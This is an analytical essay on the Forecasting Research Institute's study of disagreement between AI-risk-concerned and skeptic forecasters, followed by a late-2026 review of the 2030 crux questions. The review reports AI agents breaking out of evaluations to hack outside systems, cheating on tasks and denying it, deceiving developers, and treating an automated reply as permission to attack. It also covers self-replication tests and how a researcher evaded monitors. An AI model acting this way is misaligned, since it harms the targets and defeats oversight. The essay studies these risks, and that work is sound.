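### Questions that moved neither median

Six questions had a median VOI of zero in both groups:

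- whether US economic growth will average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030
- whether the US government will require tests of AI systems before deployment
- whether the share of Americans who see AI as a top political priority will be at least twice as high in one party as in the other
- whether AI will write five published academic review articles and five top-ten apps without human help
- whether at least four peer-reviewed papers will show AI models in different fields pursuing convergent instrumental sub-goals
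- whether at least 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists, anthropologists and complex-systems researchers will agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue such goals

More than half of the participants in each group saw economic growth as irrelevant to AI risk, which is surprising because people often treat an AI boom as an early sign of transformative AI. Some pointed out that the US economy had grown by more than 4% a year in the late 1990s, so it could do so again without AI transforming it. Others thought growth could be a good sign, because people had made AI reliable enough to use, or a bad one, because AI had become more powerful.

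The wording of the questions on instrumental sub-goals was probably at fault. Both groups considered the underlying idea important, and it is close to what the METR question tests. But Ume thought examples would be easy to produce, and Wesley thought the answer depended almost entirely on who judged them. Even when a question's subject is central to the dispute, it needs a threshold that trivial examples can't easily meet.

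The concerned group gave mandatory testing by 2030 an 80% chance, and the skeptics gave it 10%. This gap does not explain their disagreement about catastrophe. The outcome will show which group's forecast about testing was better, but the median member of each group would keep the same forecast for 2100.

### Why the expected changes are small

Participants expected to learn more from their own best question than from their group's top question. In the concerned group, the median POM of each person's best question was 5.29%, while the group's top question scored 2.43%. Among skeptics, the figures were 9.53% and 1.15%. The larger difference among skeptics suggests that they did not agree on what would change their minds. By the VOI formula, the METR question has a POM of about 8.8% for Gus, compared with 1.15% for the question about superforecasters.

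Each participant's highest score is probably an overestimate, because it is the largest of several dozen rough scores, and the largest tends to be one that is too high by chance.

Rosenberg and colleagues say at one point that a single near-term crux could explain roughly 5–10% of the disagreement between the groups. That range matches the personal bests, but those measure one person's uncertainty rather than disagreement. Only the two versions of the METR question removed more than 5% of the disagreement for the median pair.

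The report offers several explanations for such small changes. One is that 2100 is so far off that events before 2030 can reveal only a limited amount about it. The concerned group's answers give this some support, because the question on transformative growth by 2070 had a median POM of 8.93%, well above that of any question for 2030. People who expect a late peak might also learn little by 2030 because, if AI is still far from superintelligence then, its behaviour may be a poor guide to the systems they fear most, even if those systems arrive soon afterwards.

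The skeptics' low starting forecasts could also explain their tiny VOI, but their best group-wide question scored only 1.15% even by POM, which adjusts for a low start. A low start also can't explain the small changes among concerned participants, whose median forecast was 25%.

FRI may have missed better questions. Rosenberg and colleagues had hoped to find stronger ones and invite readers to look for them. They also argue that if one question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. That does not follow if they disagree only about how the question will resolve, as in FRI's hypothetical example of transformative growth by 2030. The groups gave very different chances of a yes on the METR question, but it fell short of that example because they did not agree on what a yes would mean.

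The remaining explanation, suggested by Lawsen, is that participants imagined different events when they read the same question. Gus thought a yes to the METR question would mean that developers were building AI that was hard to control and increasingly autonomous. Ash, another skeptic, could imagine an AI meeting the conditions "in an underwhelming way". Clearer resolution criteria would help, but according to the report, some of the problem would probably remain.

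FRI also asked about each event separately. An AI that can replicate and evade shutdown is more likely in a world where AI can write and deploy its own successors, so participants can't just add up the changes they expect from each event. The small scores show that no single question in the set would resolve much of the dispute by 2030, but they don't show how much several surprising answers together would change either side's forecasts.

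## How the two groups spread AI risk over the next thousand years

FRI's cruxes for 2030 revealed little about when participants expected AI to be most dangerous. The study's closest evidence on timing comes from a survey, suggested by one participant, in which FRI asked how likely it was that at least one of six bad outcomes would occur in each of three periods: before 2100, from 2100 to 2200, and from 2200 to 3023.

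Three of the outcomes are human extinction, caused deliberately by people using AI, deliberately by AI itself, or as an accident or side effect. The fourth is a fall in population to below half its 2023 level. The last two are very low well-being, caused either by people using AI to do great harm or by AI without human direction. "Very low" means that people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10. The median country in 2020–2022, Bolivia, scored about 5.7.

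The yearly rates in the table are arithmetic, dividing each median by the length of the period.

| Period | Concerned: median | Concerned: points per year | Skeptics: median | Skeptics: points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 (77 years) | 35% | 0.45 | 7.6% | 0.10 |
| 2100–2200 (100 years) | 3% | 0.03 | 12% | 0.12 |
| 2200–3023 (823 years) | 1% | 0.001 | 20% | 0.02 |
| All thousand years | 40% | | 30% | |

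The concerned group expects nearly all the danger to come this century, with the yearly risk falling about fifteenfold after 2100. If humanity reached 2100 without any of the six outcomes, the group's medians would imply only about a 6% chance of one in the next nine centuries (4/65).

The skeptics' forecasts give about the same yearly risk for this century and the next. The largest share of their total risk falls after 2200, but only because that period is so long. The date of their peak therefore depends on whether "peak" means the highest yearly risk or the period with the largest share of the total.

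Even the small rise in the skeptics' rate after 2100 may be misleading. All six outcomes require "powerful AI", FRI's term for AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains. The years before such AI exists carry none of this risk but still lower the century's average. If powerful AI arrives later than about 2037, the skeptics' 7.6% is spread over fewer than 63 years, which gives a higher rate than the 0.12 points a year of the following century. FRI asked whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100 but did not ask when it would arrive.

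The skeptics' three medians add up to 39.6%, but their total is 30%. The total comes from a separate answer, a median 70% chance that none of the outcomes happens in a thousand years, and medians need not add up to the median total. For example, if three people give risks of 10% and 0%, 10% and 20%, and 0% and 20% for two periods, the medians for the periods are 10% and 20%, but the median total is 20%. The two groups also disagree more than their similar totals suggest, since at least three-quarters of the concerned group gave humanity a lower chance of avoiding all six outcomes than the median skeptic did.

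### What the bad outcomes include

FRI also asked about each outcome separately, but only up to 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| Population falls below half its 2023 level | 5% | 1% |
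| Very low well-being, mainly through deliberate human use of AI | 2% | 4% |
| Very low well-being, mainly without human direction | 1% | 2.5% |

The two groups put most of their risk on different outcomes. Extinction makes up about two-thirds of the sum of the concerned group's medians, but less than 1% of the skeptics' sum. Very low well-being makes up 86% of the skeptics' sum.

More than half of the skeptics' sum comes from the two outcomes in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example by building a global surveillance state. For the concerned group, the share is about a tenth. The skeptics' figures are poor evidence about when misalignment risk peaks because much of the risk they describe is misuse. There is no such breakdown for the years after 2100, so we can't tell how much of their later risk comes from misalignment.

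80,000 Hours summarised the skeptics' thousand-year total as a 30% chance of "catastrophic AI outcomes". The total includes worlds where most people survive but rate their lives very poorly, so it is not a 30% chance of extinction.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree less when forecasts cover a longer period and a broader set of bad outcomes. The table shows these two changes separately, starting from the groups' final forecasts of existential catastrophe. The last three columns are calculated from the medians, and *D* is the measure of disagreement used to calculate VOD.

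| Forecast | Concerned | Skeptics | Gap in points | Ratio | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 to 1 | 0.461 |
| Any of the six outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 4.6 to 1 | 0.224 |
| Any of the six outcomes by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 to 1 | 0.019 |

Counting more outcomes accounts for most of the narrowing if the gap between the two groups is measured as a ratio. In percentage points, it widens the gap, and only the longer period narrows it. On FRI's measure, the two changes matter about equally. The groups therefore disagree about more than when the danger will come.

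### Why skeptics expect powerful AI long before AI takes over

The two groups give similar odds that powerful AI will arrive by 2100, with a median of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the skeptics. Powerful AI counts as having arrived only if more than 60% of a panel of US economists agree that AI has passed the 95% threshold.

The two groups disagree far more about when AI would go on to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as great an advantage over people as people had over other animals in 2023. When FRI asked, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never", which counts as later than any date and so makes the skeptics' median later.

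Displacement need not be a bad outcome. The skeptic who expected AI to absorb human values thought a vastly superintelligent AI would "of course" take power, and they would usually be upset if it did not.

The skeptics' median forecasts are for powerful AI by the end of this century and displacement about 350 years after that. To understand this gap, Rosenberg and colleagues analysed skeptics' written reasons and held follow-up calls with three of them. Skeptics argued that the last few percent of tasks to be automated could include many important ones that still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that physical skills are often harder for machines than abstract reasoning. An AI that reasons very well may still lack the robots it needs to control physical resources. Two skeptics expected limited gains from training on text,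 and said they would change their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data as humans do.

Skeptics also thought people might build powerful AI but not use it widely, because it costs too much or societies decide against it. Their median probability for this outcome by 2100 was 20.4%, against 4% for the concerned group. Others expected AI to remain a tool, with effects more like those of the internet, or to merge gradually with humans. In another scenario, AI would cause civilisation to collapse, and humanity would then recover and either control AI or not develop it again.

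James thought his view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He expected AGI or superintelligence to arrive later than others predicted, then to take time to become misaligned, and then to take a long time to kill everyone.

These arguments explain a delay better than they explain why it would last for centuries. Self-driving cars have taken years longer than many people predicted, but that is a small fraction of 350 years. AI that outperforms people in 95% of cognitive domains could presumably also do much of the research needed for better robots. Slow deployment is a stronger argument, but societies or costs would have to hold AI back for many generations. Rosenberg and colleagues list the gap as a subject for further research.

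The forecasts for powerful AI offer a rough way to connect dates to capability. The concerned group gives a 12% chance that powerful AI does not arrive by 2100. If it arrives later in all those cases and is as dangerous as it would have been this century, the risk after 2100 from late arrival alone would be

0.12 × (35/88) ≈ 4.8%

This is close to the 4% the group gives for the whole period after 2100, so its medians are consistent with almost all the danger coming within decades of powerful AI's arrival. For the skeptics, the same calculation gives 0.10 × (7.6/90), or about 0.8%, far below the 32% they give for the two later periods combined. They seem to expect most of the harm long after powerful AI first appears.

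The skeptics' pattern is weak evidence for the late-peak view, though it resembles what that view predicts. About half of the risk in their three medians falls before 2200, and their median date for displacement is about 250 years after that. If AI is still too weak to displace humans before 2200, people misusing it could cause much of that harm, but a misaligned superintelligence could hardly do so.

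The concerned group's pattern does not distinguish the two views of the peak either. The group expects displacement around 2045, so both the first transformative systems and AI far more capable than humans could arrive well before 2100. The 35% includes the risk from both. The survey also leaves out disasters caused by AI below the 95% threshold, such as the one Vincent feared from an AI that was superhuman at hacking but below human level elsewhere. An early-peak forecaster might assign considerable risk to such disasters.

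### Whether explosive growth would be good or bad news

FRI's other long-range question was whether the world would see transformative economic growth by 2070. It resolves yes if inflation-adjusted world GDP in some year is more than 15% above its highest level in any earlier year since 1960. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

The concerned group's median forecast for the probability of growth was 43%, with answers from 15% to 75%. The skeptics' median was 2%, with answers from 0.1% to 11.2%, so every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. People who thought growth was more likely also tended to give higher forecasts of existential catastrophe, with a correlation of 0.72.

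Participants were split on whether rapid growth is a warning sign. If the question about rapid growth resolved yes, ten would raise their forecasts of catastrophe, eight would lower them and four would not change them. In the concerned group, five would raise their forecasts and six would lower them. Among skeptics, five would raise theirs, two would lower them and four would not change them.

The table shows two participants from each group. The weighted-average rule supplies the concerned participants' current forecasts and the skeptics' forecasts after a no.

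| Participant | Chance of yes | Forecast now | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent (concerned) | 35% | 30% | 60% | 13.9% |
| Stella (concerned) | 52% | 10% | 1% | 19.8% |
| Ash (skeptic) | 2% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.09% |
| Dean (skeptic) | 11% | 1% | 0.7% | 1.04% |

Vincent thought economically useful AI and AI able to destroy the world would have much in common, so a boom would show that dangerous capabilities were near or already here. Vincent still saw substantial risk without a boom, because companies might deploy AI slowly while its capabilities became dangerous.

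Stella's answer depends on the resolution criteria, which exclude the output of AI outside human control from GDP. A yes would mean that people had built AI able to transform the economy and had kept control of it. Stella reasoned that a later catastrophe would probably require a more powerful system, the failure of existing control methods on that system, and an inability of the first systems to help create better methods. Stella also considered a war between the original systems, but found that scenario contrived.

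The criteria also count some AI catastrophes as a "no." The question resolves "no" if AI kills everyone before the economy takes off, or if a runaway AI builds a vast economy of its own. The question therefore partly tests whether humanity survives and stays in control long enough to record the growth.

By the VOI formula, the question has a POM of about 19% for Vincent and 18% for Stella, far above the concerned group's median for any question resolving by 2030. Yet a yes would widen the gap between them from 20 points to 59, while a no would narrow it to about six points and leave Stella more worried than Vincent. Across the two groups, learning the answer would increase the median pair's disagreement by an expected 5.3%.

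Some skeptics saw no connection between growth and extinction caused by AI. Flint thought that if AI caused extinction, it would be because of serious misalignment, and could not see how growth was linked to that. But Hank, another skeptic, worried that a boom would leave the whole world sharing technology created by AI, which would make it more vulnerable to disruption.

The direction of someone's update also doesn't reveal when they expect risk to peak. Suppose two forecasters who expect a late peak both think that only superintelligence is dangerous and that it carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. One gives it a 40% chance of arriving by 2100, so her forecast of catastrophe is 12%. After seeing explosive growth, she raises the chance of arrival to 90%, and her forecast rises to 27%. The other was already 90% sure it would arrive by then, so he starts at 27%. He takes growth under human control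 as a sign that alignment methods work and lowers his estimate of the risk from superintelligence to 20%, so his forecast falls to 18%.

Early-peak forecasters could split in the same way. Some might conclude from the growth that dangerous systems had arrived, and others that humanity had already survived them. FRI's participants could therefore have split even if all 22 agreed about when risk peaks.

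Observing the growth would not show when the risk peaks either. The likelihood of such growth depends mainly on how fast AI improves and how quickly people adopt it, and forecasters who expect an early peak can agree on both with those who expect a late one. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people who debate whether AI will cause such growth should pay more attention to what it would imply about risk.

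Participants' reasons are more informative than the direction of their updates. Stella's 1% after a yes fits the early-peak view because it implies that little danger would remain once people had controlled the first transformative systems. Vincent's 60% means that most of the risk in that future would come after the boom began. But Vincent did not specify whether that risk would come from the systems driving the boom or from much stronger successors, which is the point on which the two views of the peak differ.

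## How the 2030 questions stand in late 2026

Most of FRI's cruxes have until 2030 to resolve, but events in 2026 suggest how some might turn out. FRI and the expert panels specified in its criteria decide the official answers. The last column of this table gives informal judgements, based on comparing the wording in the first appendix of Rosenberg and colleagues' report with events up to early December 2026.

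| Crux | What a yes requires | Median chance in 2023: concerned, skeptics | Informal judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR question | An evaluator concludes that state-of-the-art AI can plan its own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild" | 25%, 1% | Not met |
| Shutdown after power-seeking | Developers try "to disable or destroy" an AI that cost at least $10 million, after it seeks power | 30%, 5% | Arguable |
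| AI writes AI | An AI creates a more capable AI programmer on its own initiative and deploys it "without asking for permission" | 10%, 2% | Not met on public evidence |
| Deception | A leading model demonstrates a capability for "sustained deception of human experts" | 15%, 5% | Arguable, probably not met |
| Novel mathematics | An AI is "responsible for" solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem | 10%, 20% | Impossible to tell yet |
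| AI coding | An AI can "reliably construct bug-free code" of more than 10,000 lines | 65%, 70% | Arguable |
| Required testing | A US government regulation requires tests of AI systems before deployment | 80%, 10% | Probably not met |
| Intergovernmental body | A body with a budget of at least $20 million, including the US and China, promotes and verifies AI standards | 25%, 15% | Probably not met |
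| Alignment researchers | Three of five named researchers say that their estimate of the risk "has halved" | 20%, 3% | Impossible to tell without asking them |
| Warning shot | An AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17%, 3% | Probably not met |

The 2030 questions don't all have the same deadline. The METR question runs to the end of 2030, while the coding question closes before 2030 begins. The deadline for several others is just "by 2030", which could mean either. The extra year could change an answer when AI is improving quickly.

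### The METR question, one ability at a time

To meet the resolution criteria for the first ability, an AI must be able to write detailed, workable plans for copying itself without direct human help, but it does not have to carry them out. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* (Gupta, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of whether AI models could copy themselves onto poorly secured household devices and keep spreading without human help. Small models could do the separate steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. When Anthropic removed some of the security steps, GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it. Models that can do this can presumably also plan it, so AI has probably reached the first threshold.

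The evidence on acquiring resources is more mixed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an early 2026 assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Such agents would need computing power, which is easier to take from a company that already runs them than to get elsewhere.

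A later test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that newer models could also obtain resources from outside. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control of a simulated company's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost only $168. But the models did not have to use the systems afterwards, and no security staff were working against them. Whether this counts as acquiring resources "effectively" depends on the evaluator's standard.

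The question fails on the third ability. METR found that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or make one that would survive a determined company effort to shut it down. One obstacle is that models still work through hard tasks in written reasoning, which monitoring software can read. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI, disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes.

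METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Its finding predates GPT-6 Astra, so it describes early 2026 better than late 2026.

Evaluators can also disagree about how difficult it must be to shut an AI down. On one reading, the AI only has to keep spare copies with several cloud companies. On another, it has to get into secured private computing clusters and run across them. That would take a team of human engineers, because the most advanced models need specialised hardware.

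Anthropic's experiments also complicate the METR question, which might not cover the AI that is hardest to shut down. A small model spread across household devices would be hard to remove because nobody could switch it off centrally, but the question is about state-of-the-art models, which are far too large to run on a device such as a smart oven.

These partial results should affect forecasters differently, depending on which ability they thought was the obstacle. Suppose one forecaster gave the three abilities chances of 60%, 70% and 60%, each assuming the earlier ones, and another gave 70%, 70% and 2%. Their forecasts of a yes would have been

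0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 25% and 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.02 ≈ 1%

which match the medians of the concerned group and the skeptics. If both now accept that AI has the first two abilities, their forecasts rise to 60% and 2%. The same news would move the first forecaster by 35 percentage points and the second by one. FRI did not ask for forecasts of the separate abilities, so its data can't show which participants reasoned this way.

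### What it takes to "conclude" that AI can do this "in the wild"

METR qualified its finding about rogue deployments with "plausibly", but the detailed resolution criteria require an evaluator to have "established" the abilities. The question also requires a conclusion about all three abilities together, and it would be a stretch to combine Anthropic's result on replication with AISI's on hacking and METR's on rogue deployments. A panel would also have to decide whether Anthropic, which develops the models, counts as a project with aims like METR's. That problem doesn't arise for the ten-minute version of the question, which only METR can resolve.

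Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) summarises three of that year's incidents outside controlled environments. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during evaluations, after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal.

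These agents were "in the wild" in the ordinary sense, but the accounts describe break-ins. The third criterion also requires an agent to resist attempts to shut it down once it is out.

In a small number of AISI's own runs, agents with internet access went beyond their task by taking sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its evaluations around the end of September, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

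Those precautions are sensible, but they make it harder for the METR question to resolve yes. Its criteria call for demonstrations in real-world conditions or close simulations, and evaluators now have good reason to keep agents away from the real world. A model that notices it is in a simulation may behave differently, but this is a bigger problem for predicting what an AI will choose to do than for finding out what it can do. If a model completes a difficult task in a realistic simulation, it has shown the ability even if it knew the targets were fake, whereas not attempting the task is much weaker evidence about its ability.

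Evaluators also need access to the models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI tests models before release only under voluntary agreements. In September, AISI said no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October, the British government announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, but it did not name them all.

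Even with access, evaluators may not be able to publish their evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

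All this would make a "no" answer in 2030 less reassuring. It might just mean that evaluators had tested cautiously, lacked access to the best models, or could say only that the abilities were plausible.

### Whether OpenAI's pauses count as a shutdown

The shutdown question lists seven kinds of "power-seeking behavior", including hacking and trying to get around developers' restrictions. One instance is enough, and the Hugging Face breach seems to qualify. The agents were taking part in a hacking test, but nobody had authorised them to attack Hugging Face. A leading model would probably also meet the $10 million cost threshold. The answer therefore depends mostly on whether OpenAI tried to "disable or destroy" the system.

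OpenAI took several steps that might count. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reports that the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) describes a stronger response in September. OpenAI stopped an agent's training run after the agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It also said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

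The September pause is the best argument for resolving the question as yes. The agent had circumvented OpenAI's restrictions, and the company responded by stopping the run and suspending much of what its best models could do. Under the question's wording, the developer only has to act after the power-seeking, not because of it, and the system does not have to stay disabled.

The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence, because a company can withhold a model from the public and keep running it. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December, so OpenAI had not abandoned the model family, but this does not show what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra.

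The September pause probably meets the criteria if they are read literally. A stricter reading would require OpenAI to have tried to put a whole model out of use, which goes further than stopping a training run or temporarily suspending tools. The stricter reading seems closer to why the question interested skeptics, who would have learned more from developers giving up an expensive system than from a temporary pause. FRI would have to choose between these readings.

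The label "power-seeking" may also overstate what the incidents show about AIs' goals. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority, but mainly to finish the task or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An AI that breaks into a computer to complete a test meets the criterion even if it has no lasting interest in power.

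Defenders of gradual progress predicted that visible failures would appear while people could still stop them. The incidents fit that prediction, and AISI's new controls are an example of an institution learning from one. The incidents do not count against the late-peak view, because none of these agents was capable enough to take over.

### Deception and AI that improves AI

The deception question requires more than dishonesty, since a model must be able to keep experts fooled over a sustained period. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI examined cheated on cyber tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. This shows that leading models will mislead people, but AISI found out, so this result does not qualify.

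GPT-6 Astra came closer when it deceived software developers as part of an unauthorised attack in a simulated test. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Because the attack was entirely simulated, it is doubtful evidence about deceiving human experts. METR's early-2026 assessment, which found agents much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent, also suggests the answer is no. The question may still resolve yes well before 2030, especially since it doesn't define "sustained".

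The question of AI writing AI requires separate judgments of capability and conduct. On capability, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main results of METR's assessment of Anthropic. From October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models grew about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, though that figure comes from informal polls and interviews.

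Human researchers still remained in control, and much of the gain came from using AI as an assistant. METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

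None of this meets the conduct requirement, which is that the AI must start improving AI software unasked and deploy the result without asking for permission. Improvements that its developer requested don't count, however large they are. On the published evidence, the answer is no, although because of the redactions, outsiders can't rule out smaller unauthorised changes inside a company.

Even the phrase "without asking for permission" could cause a dispute. In AISI's simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If an AI deployed its own successor after an exchange like that, it would have asked for permission, but no person would have given it. FRI's wording would then favor resolving the question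 as no, though most participants would presumably find the event as alarming as one in which the AI had not asked.

### Mathematics and coding

The mathematics question might already have an answer, depending on a claim that needs checking. In *AI #190*, thezvi mentions that OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems in October. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the model that produced them was also behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The release also includes a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another prize problem. OpenAI warns that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors.

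The Navier–Stokes claim would count only if the proof was correct and solved the prize problem itself, rather than a special case. FRI's criteria for crediting an AI are broad. An AI is responsible for a solution if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judges that people identified the key pieces by prompting it. The criteria don't specify how the panel should check that the solution is correct, which would require specialist mathematicians.

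AI has made obvious progress in coding, where the criterion is 10,000 lines of bug-free code. METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. One benchmark had agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. These results make 10,000 lines look like a low threshold, but "bug-free" is an extreme standard, since large programs by professional developers usually contain bugs.

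The word "reliably" makes the question stricter still. METR also found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, so code that passes tests may not work. FRI's question relies on the detailed rules of a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, and those rules would determine how many errors an AI could make. Someone judging by practical usefulness would probably say that AI has passed the threshold, but someone applying the literal wording could still say no in 2029.

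Neither answer would do much to settle the dispute about risk. In 2023, the two groups gave AI coding almost the same chance, and the median skeptic's forecast of catastrophe would not change either way. On mathematics, the skeptics thought a yes was twice as likely as the concerned group did. A group can correctly predict fast progress in both fields and still misjudge whether that progress leads to catastrophe.

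### Governments and the named researchers

The question about required testing produced one of the largest gaps between the groups' forecasts, but its wording could make it hard to tell who was right. To count, a US regulation need only require tests of "AI systems" before deployment, so a rule about AI in medical devices might qualify just as a rule for the most powerful general models might.

For those models, the arrangements reported in 2026 fall short of a requirement. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review, according to The Indian Express. The request suggests the government wants to examine models, but it was not a regulation. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) records that METR's president appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September,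 in a hearing on attacks by AI agents. The hearing may lead to a law, but it did not itself make testing mandatory.

The intergovernmental question is much more specific. Besides the conditions in the table, it requires the body's leaders to understand existential risk from AI well enough to satisfy a panel drawn from alignment organisations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that at the end of November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still hoping for a global agreement on AI. He plans to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. A body that checked whether both the US and China were following AI standards would already be a large part of such an agreement, so that body probably does not exist yet.

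A related crux is whether there will be an enforced international pause in AI development of at least six months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. According to The Indian Express, President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Neither a voluntary slowdown nor a pause by one company, such as OpenAI, would meet the criteria.

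The question about alignment researchers instead requires public statements in which they compare their present estimates with earlier ones. Soares, one of the five, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, so he has probably not halved his estimate.

That leaves four people, three of whom must become much less worried. If each has the same chance *p* of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of a yes is

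4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴

For this to equal the concerned group's median of 20%, *p* would have to be about 42%. But the same good news might persuade several of them at once, so the individual chances could be lower. If all four only ever changed their minds together, a 20% chance for each would give a 20% chance of a yes.

### How large a warning shot must be

Nothing in the accounts of 2026's serious incidents suggests damage near the warning-shot thresholds. The Straits Times reports that separate AI-assisted cyberattacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but it does not estimate the cost. Damage from cyberattacks can take months to add up, so the money threshold is harder to judge than the death threshold.

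FRI added rules about which damage counts when it asked participants to spend an hour on escalating warning shots. Damage means economic losses such as those from a natural disaster, so a fall in a company's share price does not count. More than 80% of a panel drawn from people who worked at Open Philanthropy in 2023 must also agree that the event would not have passed the threshold without advances in AI since 2022. A cyberattack that people carried out with AI's help could therefore count, but only if the panel thought they could not have done as much damage with older tools.

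The first disaster in the escalating version needs to cause only $1 billion of damage, while the single warning shot must cause more than $10 billion. The first half of the escalating question could therefore be complete while the single question remained open. The second disaster must be large enough that it would almost always satisfy the single version too. AI-assisted cyberattacks would reach the $1 billion threshold first, which makes it more useful for spotting early signs.

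The general "Cyberattacks" crux is a poor substitute. It requires AI to have played a part in at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks before 2030, and a breach to have killed or injured at least 100 people. The question had almost no value to the 2023 participants, because both groups' median forecasts would have been about the same whether it happened or not, even though AI's hacking ability became one of the most closely watched dangers of 2026.

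### Which questions can still separate the groups

As the answer to a crux becomes more certain, there is less left to learn from it. On the shutdown question, the concerned group's median answers were a 30% chance of a yes, with a 30% risk of catastrophe after a yes and 17.8% after a no. A forecaster who gave those answers would expect to learn less from the outcome if the September pause raised the chance of a yes to 90%.

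| Chance of yes | Present forecast of catastrophe | POM |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.5% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 28.8% | 0.6% |

The forecast has already risen by more than seven percentage points. Much of the question's information arrives when the event happens, which may be years before FRI records the answer, so the official resolution will add little. The forecaster should raise the forecast this much only if the pause resembles the event they had in mind in 2023. Someone who had imagined a developer destroying a dangerous system might reasonably raise it much less.

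By this standard, the shutdown question has lost much of its value unless FRI adopts the stricter reading. The deception question could also lose much of its value if evaluators accept brief or simulated deception. The AI coding question never separated the groups well, and progress since 2023 has made its outcome even less surprising. The outcome of the required testing question is still open, but neither group's median forecast of catastrophe depended on it.

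The METR question still has much of its value, mostly in the part about whether AI can resist a serious attempt to shut it down. Clear evidence that it can would still surprise the skeptics, and a clear failure under demanding tests would reassure much of the concerned group. FRI could make the question more useful by publishing a separate forecast for the third ability and specifying how hard the evaluators must try to shut the AI down.

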